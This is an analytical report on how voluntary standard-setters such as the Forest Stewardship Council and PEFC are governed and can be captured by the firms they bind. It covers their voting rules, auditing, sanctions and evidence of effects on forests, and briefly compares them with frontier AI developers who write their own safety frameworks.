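# Frontier AI industry bodies compared with forest and carbon standard-setters

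## How voluntary standards work and how they get captured

A voluntary standard is a set of rules for business conduct that firms adopt without being legally required to. A private body, called a standard-setter, writes the rules. Many standard-setters also control which firms may publicly claim to meet them. Some firms sign up because their buyers ask for it or because a label brings a better price, and others because they want to repair a reputation that campaigners have damaged.

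Some of the best-known voluntary standards are in forestry and the carbon market. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC) run rival labels for wood and paper. Gold Standard and Verra write rules for carbon credits. Each credit is a tradable certificate representing one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that has been avoided or removed. More recently, the companies that build the most powerful AI systems have begun to write rules for themselves and set up industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum.

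Private regulators that work across borders barely existed in 1985, according to *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance* (Abbott, Green and Keohane), which cites later research covering 30 institutions that set standards for voluntary carbon markets alone. In *Strengthening international regulation through transnational new governance* (2009), the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal attribute the growth to a stand-off between non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and firms. After disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, NGOs demanded stricter control of international business. Most firms fought binding law, though a growing number of large ones accepted voluntary commitments. Meanwhile, production had spread along supply chains across many countries, where conventional regulation struggled to follow. NGOs and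 firms, sometimes together, built private schemes to fill the gap.

Abbott and Snidal separate these schemes from technical standards, such as an agreed size for shipping containers. A technical standard largely enforces itself, because a firm gains little by making a container that fits nobody's ship. Under rules on logging or pollution, firms face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating although all do better if nobody cheats. If ten timber companies sell under one green label, all ten profit from its good name, but each would profit a little more by also felling the trees along its stream banks, as long as the other nine left theirs standing. Such a scheme therefore needs someone to check compliance and a penalty for cheating.

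### Four jobs and one plank

A full standards system involves four jobs: writing the rule, checking that firms comply with it, supervising the checkers, and controlling what firms can claim publicly. One organisation could do all four, but FSC's system splits them up, as the example of a plank with the FSC logo shows.

FSC writes separate standards for managing forests, for making and trading forest products, and for the auditors who inspect both, according to its *Certification system*. FSC's *Governance* explains that its more than 1,000 members vote in three groups, called chambers (economic, environmental and social). Each chamber holds a third of the total vote, however many members it has.

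Independent certification bodies carry out the audits and issue the certificates. FSC does no auditing itself because it regards that as a conflict of interest. The owner of the forest the plank came from hires one of these bodies. An auditor assesses the forest and makes a recommendation, and a second expert who took no part in the audit reviews the work before the certification body decides. Anyone can read the report.

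The log then goes to a sawmill, which needs its own certificate for "chain of custody", the record that links a finished product back to a certified source. According to FSC UK's *Do I need FSC certification?*, the mill collects quotes from certifiers, chooses one, sets up a management system and undergoes an audit. If it passes, it receives a certificate code and a second code that licenses it to use the trademark. The shop that sells the finished product usually needs only a simpler promotional licence. However, according to FSC's *Chain of custody certification*, a seller of building products, such as planks, needs the full certificate if its customers will report the wood to a green building programme.

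Certifiers must themselves be approved and supervised, a process called accreditation. In FSC's system, a company named Assurance Services International (ASI) does this. ASI assesses each certifier every year, in its offices, remotely and in the field, and can suspend one that falls short. ASI has contracts with certifiers but not with the mill, so it cannot suspend the mill or order it to fix problems. It reports the problem to the certifier, which has to consider the information but may dispute ASI's interpretation. FSC and ASI also undergo regular audits against the requirements of the ISEAL Alliance, a membership organisation for sustainability standards.

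FSC controls the public claim about the plank because it owns the logo. The forest owner and the mill may print the logo only under a licence agreement with FSC. If either breaks the rules, its certifier can suspend or end the certificate, and FSC can block the firm from the system. These are the only penalties, and the firm may still cut and sell wood without the label if the country's law allows it.

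### Who writes the rule and who checks it

Many labels use the term "third-party," which can refer to the independence of whoever wrote the rule or of whoever checks compliance.

| | Who writes the standard | Who does the check |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | The firm that the standard binds | The firm itself |
| Second-party | A trade body or a buyer with a stake in the firm | A trade body or a buyer with a stake in the firm |
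| Third-party | A body independent of both | A body independent of both |

An industry can write its own rules and still let outsiders check whether it follows them. Lambin and Thorlakson (2018) classify voluntary sustainability standards by who sets them and who monitors them. They give GlobalGAP, a farming standard, and Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, as examples of standards set by groups of companies. In their classification, such standards may have first-, second- or third-party monitoring.

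Outsiders can also write a standard but leave each company as the only judge of whether it complies. The Global Reporting Initiative, which the UN Environment Programme helped to create, publishes standards for companies' reports on their social and environmental record. In *International regulation without international government*, Abbott and Snidal (2010) reported that the organisation at the time largely confined itself to issuing those standards and did not monitor, certify or enforce their use.

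Knowing that a label's auditor is independent tells a buyer little about who governs the label. Northern Ireland's state forests hold both FSC and PEFC certificates, and one outside certifier, Soil Association Certification, verifies them, according to DAERA, the region's agriculture and environment department. In the United Kingdom, both labels accept compliance with the same woodland standard. Wood from the same forest, checked by the same auditor, can therefore carry either label, even though the two organisations behind them had quite different founders.

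### What capture is, and how it happens

A standard-setter is captured when its rules, or its enforcement of them, come to serve the firms they bind at the expense of its stated aim. A standard is credible when outsiders trust the claims firms make under it and those claims hold up when tested. Outsiders may well trust a label whose claims would fail a test, at least until someone runs one.

A lenient rule is weak evidence of capture on its own. Abbott (2012) observes in *Engaging the public and the private in global sustainability governance* that standards businesses write for themselves are typically less demanding than those of civil society groups, but an NGO's standard has to offer firms enough to make joining worthwhile. When a standard-setter relaxes a requirement, it may be giving in to its members, or it may be making a reasonable concession to bring more forest under some rules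 instead of none. The text of the rule rarely shows which, so one has to look at who pressed for the change and what happened in the forests afterwards.

Voting is the most visible route to capture. If every member has one vote, companies that can afford to join in large numbers can outvote everyone else. FSC prevents this by giving each chamber a fixed share of the votes, so a hundred new timber companies in its economic chamber would not increase that chamber's voting power. Fixed shares do not guarantee equal influence, though. Abbott reports a view among scholars that business offsets the influence of "green" participants even in schemes the two sides run together.

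The mill chooses and pays its auditor, so a certifier known for failing its clients risks losing them to a more lenient competitor. FSC does not control these fees, but it requires each certifier to publish its general fee schedule and keep a committee that watches for commercial pressure on its decisions. These safeguards make a bought verdict harder to hide, but the certifier still depends on the mill for payment. FSC's refusal to audit against its own standard removes a different conflict of interest. A standard-setter that depends on fees from the firms it certifies also has some reason to keep those firms content.

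Expertise gives firms influence even where they have few votes and provide no funding. The European Environment Agency's *Global governance* points out that actors outside government may hold the technological knowledge needed to design changes in an industry. Rule-writers who cannot judge what is feasible, or what it would cost, depend on those who can. Abbott describes two kinds of power that businesses draw from their expertise, resources and authority over their own operations. "Go-it-alone power" lets firms set up a standard that suits them without anyone's help and so pre-empt a stricter one. "Inclusion power" comes from the difficulty others have in running an effective scheme without them.

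Lastly, firms can leave a voluntary standard if they want to. In the United States, the forest industry's trade association created a competitor to FSC, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. *Direct targeting as an NGO political strategy* examines why pressure from campaigners did not bring American forest companies into FSC, although companies in Europe had adopted it widely. When there are several schemes, a firm can choose the one that suits it, and the research that *Assembling an experimentalist regime* draws on suggests that this weakens regulation across borders. Abbott and colleagues explain part of the reason. Bodies that certify carbon credits all need members, funding and recognition from the market, and competition for these increases as more bodies form. A strict body may lose members to a laxer one, and the fear of this could lead it to weaken a draft rule before anyone has left.

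Firms' ability to leave a scheme does not always lead to a race to the bottom, because a firm that drops a label loses sales where buyers insist on it. The European Environment Agency notes that campaigners can act as a counterweight where a business depends on its reputation, and it does not expect business to dominate every time. It also records a fear that self-regulation lets governments "off the hook". A private scheme could meet its members' stated aims in good faith and still do harm if it led a legislature to believe that no law was needed.

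### The governance triangle

Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *The Governance Triangle*, devised a triangular map to compare schemes with such different origins. States, firms and NGOs are at the corners, and a scheme's position depends on the part each plays in running it. The map has seven zones. One kind of actor dominates in each corner zone, two share control along each side, and all three have a significant part in the centre. *Sustainability governance of the Danish bioeconomy*, which applies the map to farming, puts ordinary law in the states' corner, self-regulation in the firms' corner, and joint efforts between firms and NGOs on the side between the firms' and NGOs' corners.

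Abbott's later article sorts three of the four forest and carbon bodies by the same kinds of actor. It places Gold Standard in the NGO corner and FSC, with its mixed membership, on the side between firms and NGOs. It groups Verra's main programme, the Verified Carbon Standard, with business, since the International Emissions Trading Association developed it with the World Economic Forum, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development and The Climate Group. The fit is a little loose, because The Climate Group is a non-profit. The fourth body, PEFC, began with forest owners, so judging by its founders, it sits in or near the firms' corner.

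A scheme's position on the triangle leaves out a lot. Firms and NGOs write FSC's rules together, but certifiers paid by the audited firms check compliance, and FSC's position doesn't show this. Having a seat in a scheme also doesn't show how much the occupant can achieve there.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build at great expense. Binding law on these models is recent and patchy, and developers know more than outsiders about what their systems can do, so they write many of the rules themselves. Much of this takes the form of safety frameworks, published policies in which each developer decides for itself which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when it finds them.

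Five questions get at what the triangle leaves out, and they apply to a timber label and an AI industry body alike:

1. Who founded it? The founding coalition, meaning the organisations that created the body and wrote its first constitution, decides who gets a seat before there are any rules to argue about.
2. Who votes on the rules, and can one group outvote all the others?
3. Who pays, both for the standard-setter and for the checks?
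4. Who checks whether firms comply, and does anyone supervise the checkers?
5. What sanction follows when a firm breaks the rules, and who has the power to impose it?

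## The Forest Stewardship Council: equal votes for business, environmental and social members

Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro could not agree on how to stop deforestation. Some campaigners favoured boycotts of forest products, but boycotts lowered the value of forest land. FSC's *Our History* presents certification as the alternative and dates the start of negotiations among environmental groups, timber companies, traders and forestry unions to 1990. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental diplomacy, counted ten country and regional consultations before the founding assembly met in Toronto in October 1993. The first voting rules gave economic members, who represented business, a quarter of the votes and gave a joint chamber of social and environmental members the rest. In 1996 the members split the joint chamber in two and gave each of the three chambers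 a third of the vote.

### How much one vote weighs

FSC's highest authority is its General Assembly, which is open to all members and meets at least once every three years. FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the French version of its constitution, divides each chamber into two sub-chambers, one for members from richer countries (the North) and one for members from poorer countries (the South), each with half of the chamber's vote. Each of the six sub-chambers therefore has a sixth of the total vote. Individuals can join as well as organisations, but the individuals in a sub-chamber may together hold no more than 10% of its vote.

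Only individuals and non-profit organisations can join the social and environmental chambers. The economic chamber is for members whose main interest is commercial, including paper companies, furniture shops, consultants, trade associations and state-owned forest enterprises. It also includes certifiers, so Soil Association Certification, which checks Northern Ireland's state forests, can vote on the rules it audits against. Verra and the Gold Standard Foundation are also economic members. FSC's statutes bar certifiers, state-controlled bodies and trade associations from its board, which has 12 seats, four for each chamber.

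FSC's list of its members at the end of July 2025 contains about 1,280 names (FSC, 2025). The table shows the approximate number of members in each sub-chamber and the share of the total vote that one member would hold if everyone voted. The calculation uses the split described on FSC's membership page, which gives organisations 90% of each sub-chamber's vote and individuals 10%.

| Sub-chamber | Organisations | Individuals | Vote of one organisation | Vote of one individual |
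|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic North | 239 | 67 | 0.06% | 0.025% |
| Economic South | 175 | 190 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| Environmental North | 63 | 42 | 0.24% | 0.040% |
| Environmental South | 40 | 187 | 0.38% | 0.009% |
| Social North | 47 | 48 | 0.32% | 0.035% |
| Social South | 69 | 113 | 0.22% | 0.015% |

Each sub-chamber has 16.7% of the total vote, and its organisations share 15 percentage points of that. Environmental South has 40 organisations and Economic North has 239, so one southern environmental group has about six times the vote of one northern company and about 42 times the vote of an individual in its own sub-chamber. Individuals make up roughly half of FSC's membership but share a tenth of the vote.

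These weights vary with turnout because FSC calculates them from the votes members cast. If only 20 of the 40 southern environmental organisations voted, each would count for twice as much as if all 40 had voted.

When timber companies join, they dilute only the votes of other companies in their sub-chamber. The Brazilian pulp producer Suzano has 11 entries on the 2025 list, nine of them in Economic South. Together these carry just under 1% of the total vote, which mostly reduces the share held by other southern businesses. The conservation network WWF has 21 entries, including 16 of the 63 organisations in Environmental North. If all its offices voted the same way, they would carry nearly 6% of the total. A large organisation can therefore increase its share of its own chamber's vote by enrolling its branches.

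The system also depends on putting members in the right chamber. A forestry consultant who joined the environmental chamber as an individual would dilute the environmental vote, though the 10% cap limits the effect. In 2025 members passed a motion on the criteria for assigning new members to chambers. Under the statutes, the board must now consider an applicant's interest and expertise in the chamber's field, and existing members can challenge an application.

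### Who can block a motion

Members change FSC's rules by passing motions. The assembly's rules of procedure, from FSC (2025), set three conditions for a valid vote:

- members holding more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part;
- more than half of the vote in each chamber is in favour;
- at least two thirds of the vote overall is in favour.

Abstentions count towards the first condition but not the other two. A motion with 60% support in every chamber would fail because it falls short of two thirds overall. A motion with unanimous support from environmental and social members but only 49% from business would also fail, even with 83% of the total vote in favour.

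Half the votes in one chamber, or a sixth of the total, are enough to block a motion. Since each sub-chamber holds exactly half of its chamber's votes, the northern companies could block any motion by all voting against it, even if every other FSC member supported it. The southern environmental members could do the same. If everyone voted, about 47 environmental organisations would be enough to block a motion, while the economic chamber would need about 200 members.

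The October 2022 assembly in Bali shows how this works. Earthsight, a British group that investigates environmental crime and is one of FSC's harshest critics, reports the results by chamber in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms which motions failed.

Motion 30 would have required FSC to track volumes of certified wood throughout its system. Suppose a mill buys 100 cubic metres of certified timber and sells 150 cubic metres as certified. Its certificate is genuine, and an auditor who looks only at the mill's books may miss the extra 50. A tracking system would compare what each firm says it sold with what its customers say they bought. The motion won 74% of the total vote, including 90% of the environmental chamber. Because the chambers have equal weight, about 86% of the social chamber must also have backed it. The motion failed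 because the economic chamber voted 54% to 46% against it. It would have passed if about one in 25 economic votes had gone the other way.

Motion 54 failed for the same reason. According to Earthsight, it would have stopped firms from advertising a chain-of-custody certificate unless they handled some certified wood. FSC's own title for the motion is milder, describing it as "motivating" firms to increase their share of certified products. It won 69% of the overall vote, but 74% of the economic chamber opposed it. Earthsight also blames an economic veto for the defeat of Motion 5, on the culture at FSC's headquarters. That example is weaker because the motion got only 52% of the total vote, which was also below the two-thirds threshold.

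Environmental and social members used their vetoes in Bali too. A board member proposed Motion 34, which would have changed the process and grounds for expelling a member. Earthsight saw it as a way to remove groups that publicly criticised FSC, some of which had signed an open letter the year before. In the economic chamber, 73% voted in favour, but the environmental and social chambers rejected it. The motion might well have passed under a simple majority of members, since businesses outnumber campaign groups in FSC.

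All three chambers approved the most consequential decision in Bali by large majorities, with 90% support among environmental members. Until then, FSC had refused to certify most plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. Motion 37 moved the cut-off date to the end of 2020, which let pulp and paper companies that had cleared large areas of rainforest in between seek certification. These companies had lobbied for the change for years, and the campaign group Rainforest Action Network fought it. Many environmental members hoped that companies wanting the label would repair some of the harm they had done. The environmental chamber could have blocked the motion, and whether it made a good bargain is open to dispute.

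At the next assembly, in Panama in October 2025, members passed 16 of the 36 motions they voted on, according to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). A wood-tracking motion passed this time, but it was much less demanding than the 2022 version. FSC (2025) titled it "a roadmap" for a digital system. Under the motion, FSC will evaluate whether all certificate holders might adopt a tracking system and outline a process for discussing it further with members. FSC also launched a tracking platform, FSC Trace, in 2025, but the motion did not oblige firms to use it.

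A veto can therefore delay or weaken a proposal without defeating it for good. Forest restoration took even longer. In 2017 the economic chamber rejected a motion for a restoration strategy, according to *Is the Forest Stewardship Council going to stay fit for purpose* (2017), a commentary in the environmental news outlet Mongabay. The commentary suggests that companies probably wanted mainly to keep costs down. Eight years later, members passed a motion headed "FSC Shall Certify Restoration".

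FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists all the motions of 2025, and comparing it with the motions that passed shows which failed. Members rejected proposals on the integrity of certification, the oversight of auditors, and protection for Indigenous peoples living in voluntary isolation. They also rejected a motion to change the voting weights of individuals and organisations. Only members can see the full details of motions, and the public results do not show whether the business, environmental or social chamber blocked each failed motion.

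Another failed motion would have created a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples. Indigenous organisations can already join the existing chambers, and a permanent committee of Indigenous representatives advises the board. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed letting members submit a new version of the motion during the assembly week, when the rules otherwise banned new motions. If a fourth chamber had the same weight as the others, each existing chamber's share of the vote would drop from a third to a quarter, and Indigenous members would gain a veto of their own.

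FSC's board cannot ignore a motion that the assembly passes, and under the statutes neither the board nor the staff may modify it. The board and staff have some room in how they carry it out, and the board must report back if the decision proves impossible or has unwanted side effects.

### What FSC can do to a company

In October 2022 FSC blocked An Viet Phat, a large Vietnamese maker of wood pellets, from its system because the company had made false claims. The block was supposed to last three and a half years, but Earthsight points out that FSC let the company back in after 14 months, in December 2023. The penalty was serious for a firm whose customers wanted certified pellets, but a block deters companies less if they expect to return early.

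FSC's widest sanction comes from its Policy for Association. A certificate covers a particular forest or factory, whereas this policy covers a company's conduct in forestry anywhere, including on land it has never asked FSC to certify. Without it, a company could run a few model forests under the FSC label while clearing rainforest elsewhere. The policy rules out:

- illegal logging and trade in illegal timber;
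- violations of traditional or human rights;
- destruction of areas with high conservation value;
- large-scale conversion of natural forest;
- the use of genetically modified trees;
- violations of core labour standards.

If FSC finds a serious breach, it can "disassociate" from the company, which then loses its certificates and the right to use the trademark.

The Korindo case shows how slowly this can go. Korindo is a Korean-Indonesian conglomerate with timber and palm oil businesses. In 2017 the campaign group Mighty Earth complained to FSC that the company was clearing rainforest for palm oil in Indonesia, mainly in Papua. The palm oil plantations were not FSC-certified, but Korindo held FSC certificates for other operations. FSC's investigators concluded that Korindo had converted more than 30,000 hectares of natural forest in five years and had violated the rights of local communities.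 In 2019 the board kept the association on condition that Korindo make improvements and compensate for the damage. FSC and Korindo could not agree on how to verify this independently, and FSC ended the association in October 2021, more than four years after the complaint.

The board had hesitated before. In December 2016 it put Schweighofer, an Austrian timber company accused of buying illegally cut wood in Romania, on probation. Two months later, after protests, it disassociated from the company. Both cases are evidence that FSC will expel a large company, but they also suggest that it looks for a milder solution first and that outside pressure influences its decisions.

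Members face a separate procedure. A board member, or any FSC member with the support of two others, can propose expelling a member for breaking the Policy for Association. The accused member has a month to respond, and if it contests the board's finding, the General Assembly decides. In 2025 the assembly passed a motion on adherence to the policy, and the statutes now require all members to sign a self-declaration accepting each new version, which is a first-party check. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) also lists a motion to improve the handling of complaints under the policy, but the assembly did not get to a vote on it. FSC's staff have been revising the complaints procedure separately.

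A company that FSC has expelled can try to return through the Remedy Framework, which took effect in 2023. Independent assessors establish what harm the company did, the company agrees a plan with the people affected, and a third party verifies that the company carries it out. The framework supports the bargain in Motion 37. It deals with what the Jakarta Post opinion article *Motion 28 at FSC General Assembly risks stalling remedy progress* (2025) describes as "unacceptable" social and environmental harm between 1994 and 2020.

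Rainforest Action Network called the reopening a "massive risk" to FSC's reputation. It pointed to two Indonesian paper groups, APP and APRIL, which it said had cleared more than two million hectares for pulp plantations. FSC disassociated from APP in 2007. Such a company could start using the label in its marketing well before the forest has grown back. The counterargument is that exclusion alone gives nothing to the communities who lost their land. At an FSC forum in Jakarta in June 2025, participants including affected communities wanted the framework to proceed faster and have a wider scope.

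Motion 28 at the Panama assembly called for safeguards on how FSC applies the framework. The Jakarta Post article opposed it as a threat to progress in Indonesia, and it did not pass. The main test of the framework will be whether a large company completes its remedy, including the most expensive parts, before its products carry the label again.

### Critics and scandals

Greenpeace International, which had supported FSC since its early years, let its membership lapse in 2018. It argued that FSC applied its standards unevenly and that a certificate gave too little assurance where the rule of law was weak. However, Greenpeace USA and Greenpeace Aotearoa, in New Zealand, were still on FSC's membership list in July 2025.

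Two years after that departure, Earthsight published an investigation linking illegally logged timber from the Ukrainian Carpathians to FSC-certified suppliers of Ikea, one of FSC's founding members. Earthsight later made similar findings about wood from Siberia. In 2021 it organised an open letter calling for systemic reform of FSC, which 33 other NGOs signed.

These investigations show that illegal wood can pass through several certified firms without anyone stopping it. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Earthsight looks for the worst cases. FSC does not seem to know how often it happens either. After members passed a motion in 2017 on threats to the system's integrity, FSC commissioned a report. According to Earthsight, which saw it, the report acknowledged the danger in letting firms pay their own certifiers and recommended research into "how deep and how widespread"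 the problems were. FSC worried that a different payment model would raise costs and deter firms, and the members' discussion in 2021 ended without a solution.

FSC has instead put more effort into checking high-risk trade. Its investigators compare the records of buyers and sellers in selected supply chains. A work plan for Eurasia is meant to keep Russian timber out of certified products and to strengthen auditing in China and Türkiye. FSC has also brought certifiers and its accreditation body, ASI, together in Beijing to discuss how to detect fraud. This is a sensible response to laundering, but it catches false claims only in the supply chains FSC decides to investigate, whereas Motion 30 of 2022 would have covered all of them.

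### Effects on forests and wildlife

None of this shows whether forests do better under FSC's rules. By the end of 2025, FSC-certified forests covered 171.4 million hectares, an area larger than Mongolia. Only about 8% of this was tropical forest, where deforestation is worst and much of the research has been done.

FSC's annual report highlights a study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*. Using data on 70 countries from 2000 to 2021, they found that FSC certification helped maintain or increase forest cover, most strongly in lower-middle-income countries. The study's breadth is useful, but comparing countries is an imprecise way to measure the effect of certification. A country with a capable forest service may have both more certificates and less deforestation, without one causing the other. National forest cover also depends on much land that FSC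 has never certified.

In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), Allen Blackman, Leonard Goff and Marisol Rivera Planter matched certified forests in Mexico with similar uncertified ones and compared how deforestation changed in the two groups after certification. This method controls for fixed differences between forests, such as remoteness, and for trends that affected both groups. They found no statistically significant effect on deforestation, though this does not prove that the effect was zero. Owners who sought certification may have been keeping their forests standing already, which would have left little deforestation to prevent.

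The strongest evidence in FSC's favour concerns wildlife. For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (*Nature*, 2024), Joeri Zwerts and colleagues placed camera traps in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, seven of them FSC-certified. The cameras took 1.3 million photos of 55 mammal species and recorded mammals more often in the certified concessions. The difference was largest for animals over 10 kilograms and for highly threatened species such as forest elephants and gorillas. In the uncertified concessions, rodents and other small animals made up a larger share of the total.

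Hunting is the likely explanation. Logging roads let hunters reach areas that used to be remote, and certified companies must control access and close roads they no longer need. The researchers had no camera surveys from before certification, so some certified concessions may have started out with more wildlife. But such differences are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gap is widest among the large animals that hunting affects most.

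The African and Mexican results are compatible because deforestation figures measure only whether the trees are still there. FSC's rules mostly govern how a company logs, and a company can log a forest for decades without clearing it. Deforestation figures also miss the loss of wildlife, since a forest whose elephants have been killed by hunters looks much the same in satellite images.

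## PEFC: the forest owners' alternative

Associations of family forest owners in Europe founded PEFC, originally short for Pan European Forest Certification, in 1999, six years after FSC's first assembly. The founders came from countries such as Finland, Germany and Austria, where families own much of the forest in small plots. PEFC says it was created to meet the requirements of smallholders.

FSC suited these owners badly. A family with 20 hectares may sell timber only once in several years, so the cost of an audit is a far greater burden for it than for a company with 200,000 hectares. Family owners also had little say in FSC, because they shared the economic vote with paper companies and retailers.

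Group certification, which FSC also offers, lets many owners share one certificate, which lowers the cost. In Wallonia, in southern Belgium, a private owner applies for the PEFC label through the Royal Forestry Society and signs a charter of 14 commitments, according to Wallonia's *Requesting PEFC certification*. By the end of 2018, PEFC had more than 750,000 forest owners in its system.

### How PEFC endorses a national scheme

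Under PEFC, each country writes its own forest standard, which PEFC endorses if it meets an international benchmark. FSC instead adapts one set of global principles to each country. The steps below come from PEFC's *Developing a National Forest Certification System* (2019), a manual for countries that want to join, and from PEFC's *International Endorsement*.

1. The country's forest owners start the process or give it their support.
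2. A national body sets up a working group of interested parties. The group drafts a standard, consults the public and seeks consensus on the final text.
3. The organisation that will run the scheme joins PEFC, applies for endorsement and pays an assessment fee, typically €15,000 to €30,000 in 2019.
4. PEFC appoints an outside assessor from its register and publishes the scheme's documents for 60 days of comment.
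5. The assessor compares the scheme with the benchmark, drawing on the comments and any field trips.
6. PEFC's board makes a recommendation and its General Assembly votes. Endorsement takes a two-thirds majority.

Wood certified under the national scheme can then carry the PEFC label anywhere in the world. A country starting from nothing needs two to three years to get this far.

The first step matters most for who controls the rules. An environmental group cannot bring PEFC to a country whose forest owners do not want it. PEFC reasons that the people who must carry out the rules should be committed to them from the start, but this also gives owners a veto before any rules are drafted.

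The assessor is better protected from commercial pressure than the auditor in a sawmill, because PEFC, not the applicant, appoints the assessor. However, PEFC has removed one layer of scrutiny. Until 2017 a panel of experts reviewed each assessor's report, but now PEFC's own staff do. PEFC (2019) explains that the panel had little influence on the quality of assessments and that dropping it would save time and money.

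PEFC endorses a country's rules and procedures, and certifiers then check the forests and mills. PEFC relies on general accreditation bodies to supervise certifiers, whereas FSC uses ASI. For chain-of-custody work, each of these bodies must belong to a mutual recognition arrangement run by the International Accreditation Forum, according to IAF (2025).

Since 2017, endorsements have had no expiry date. The national body must start a review within five years of approving its forest standard, and a revised scheme must pass a new assessment within three years of that deadline. Changes to the benchmark therefore reach forests slowly. China's scheme was endorsed in 2014, and its revision began in November 2019, according to Indufor (2023), the consultancy that assessed it. PEFC had issued a new forest management benchmark in 2018, but the assessment of China's revised scheme began only in early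 2021. The latest benchmark took effect in November 2024, and PEFC (2026) reports in its annual review that 11 members have won endorsement against it, out of 51 countries with endorsed schemes.

### Who votes

PEFC has no chambers. According to PEFC's *General Assembly*, each national member has one to seven votes, depending on its membership fee. International stakeholder members, which are mostly companies and trade associations, have one vote each.

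PEFC's *30th General Assembly Minutes* (2024) lists 142 eligible votes in May 2024. The 33 stakeholder members held 33 of them (23%), leaving 109 for the 56 national members. Some national members are owners' associations, such as the Croatian Union of Private Forest Owners Associations. Others are state bodies, such as the Guyana Forestry Commission, or business groups, such as the Federation of Thai Industries.

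At the end of 2025 there were again 33 stakeholder members, none of them an environmental campaign group. All but two were companies or associations of businesses, forest owners or contractors. The exceptions were an international federation of building and wood workers' unions and RECOFTC, a non-profit that supports community forestry in Asia.

The lack of a counterweight matters more than the voting power of any one company. Suzano, a pulp producer with 11 FSC memberships, has one vote in PEFC, or about 0.7% of the 2024 votes.

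If ten environmental groups joined PEFC and voted against a proposal to let owners fell trees closer to streams, while all the existing members voted for it, the proposal would pass by 142 votes to 10. If it needed a two-thirds majority, as endorsements do, it would take 72 environmental groups to stop it, more than twice the number of stakeholder members of every kind. In FSC, the environmental chamber could defeat the same proposal alone.

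If the ten groups propose a wider no-felling strip along streams and the owners and companies oppose it, the proposal fails in PEFC. It also fails in FSC, because the economic chamber has its own veto. FSC's equal chambers make it hard to tighten or loosen the rules, while PEFC's system makes either change easy for owners who agree with one another.

Campaigners have more influence at an earlier stage. *Making forest certification work for everybody*, an article republished by PEFC's Indonesian member, IFCC, explains that working groups, not the Assembly, write the content of standards, and that they work by consensus. PEFC's *Standard Setting* (2017) takes its vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, which defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. Under that definition, an environmental group that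 stayed in the working group and kept objecting could hold up a draft, but if it left, the others could reach consensus without it.

The May 2024 votes suggest that little conflict reaches the Assembly. Members approved the minutes, the accounts, a new standard for certifiers and a new board member, with a few abstentions and no recorded votes against. PEFC had wanted an environmental NGO from Africa for the board seat, but nobody nominated a suitable candidate, so it widened the search to the southern hemisphere. It is still asking environmental and social NGOs to join as stakeholder members.

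### Did competition raise the rules?

Some people think FSC's example led rival industry-backed schemes to raise their standards, while others think FSC kept its own standards lower because firms could leave for an easier label. Three studies address this question, but they measured different things.

In *Governing Through Markets* (2004), Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom studied support for FSC among forest companies and landowners in British Columbia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Sweden. They found that FSC more easily won over companies that depended on exports to buyers under pressure from campaigners, while well-organised industries and landowners were better able to resist. This helps explain why PEFC became established among Europe's family owners, but support for a label does not show how strict its rules are.

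Christine Overdevest examined the schemes' rules in *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010). She argued that competition had gradually strengthened the industry-backed schemes, because public comparisons with FSC exposed their weak points and gave them a reason to catch up.

*Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* (2020) is the most precise of the three. In it, Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott compared FSC's American rules with those of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), the industry-backed rival that PEFC later endorsed. They argue that researchers had often disagreed because they meant different things by a "strict" standard, and separate three measures. Scope is the range of issues a standard covers, such as whether it deals with streams at all. Prescriptiveness is how far it dictates what a firm must do. A rule requiring an unlogged strip along every stream is more prescriptive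 than one requiring a policy on water. The performance level is how much the standard demands, such as a strip of 10 metres or one of 30.

Both FSC and SFI became more prescriptive over time, but FSC changed more, and the gap between them widened. FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost firms money, while many of SFI's may even have benefited the firms that adopted them. A count of new rules would therefore overstate how much more demanding SFI had become.

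These results are evidence against a simple race to the bottom, at least in the United States. They also weaken the claim that SFI was catching up. It is harder to know whether FSC would have become stricter still without a rival. FSC worried that a new way of paying auditors would deter firms, which suggests that the risk of firms leaving does restrain it. That restraint may grow as more buyers accept either label. Recent updates to LEED, an American rating system for green buildings, let PEFC-certified wood earn credits, so timber firms supplying LEED projects have less reason to pay for a more demanding label.

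Rivalry with FSC is only one possible cause of stricter rules. PEFC has also responded to pressure from legislators by aligning its system with the European Union's deforestation law, which restricts the sale of products from recently cleared land.

### What the certified area shows

At the end of 2025, PEFC-endorsed schemes covered 296.0 million hectares in 46 countries, compared with FSC's 171.4 million. The PEFC total was 1.2 million hectares lower than a year earlier, despite a gain of 2.2 million in the Republic of the Congo.

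PEFC began with European family forest owners, but its largest scheme by far, measured by area, is now SFI, which American industry created. SFI's forests in Canada and the United States covered 144.9 million hectares, or 49% of the PEFC total. Finland, Sweden and Germany together had 42.4 million.

The FSC and PEFC totals overlap because some forests hold both certificates. In slides presented in 2025, PEFC reported a certified area of over 293 million hectares, or 71% of the world's certified forest. That implies a world total of about 413 million hectares, of which some 120 million would have only FSC certification. Subtracting those 120 million from FSC's total of 171.4 million leaves roughly 50 million hectares with both certificates. This estimate is crude because the figures come from different dates and the result depends on how PEFC calculated its percentage.

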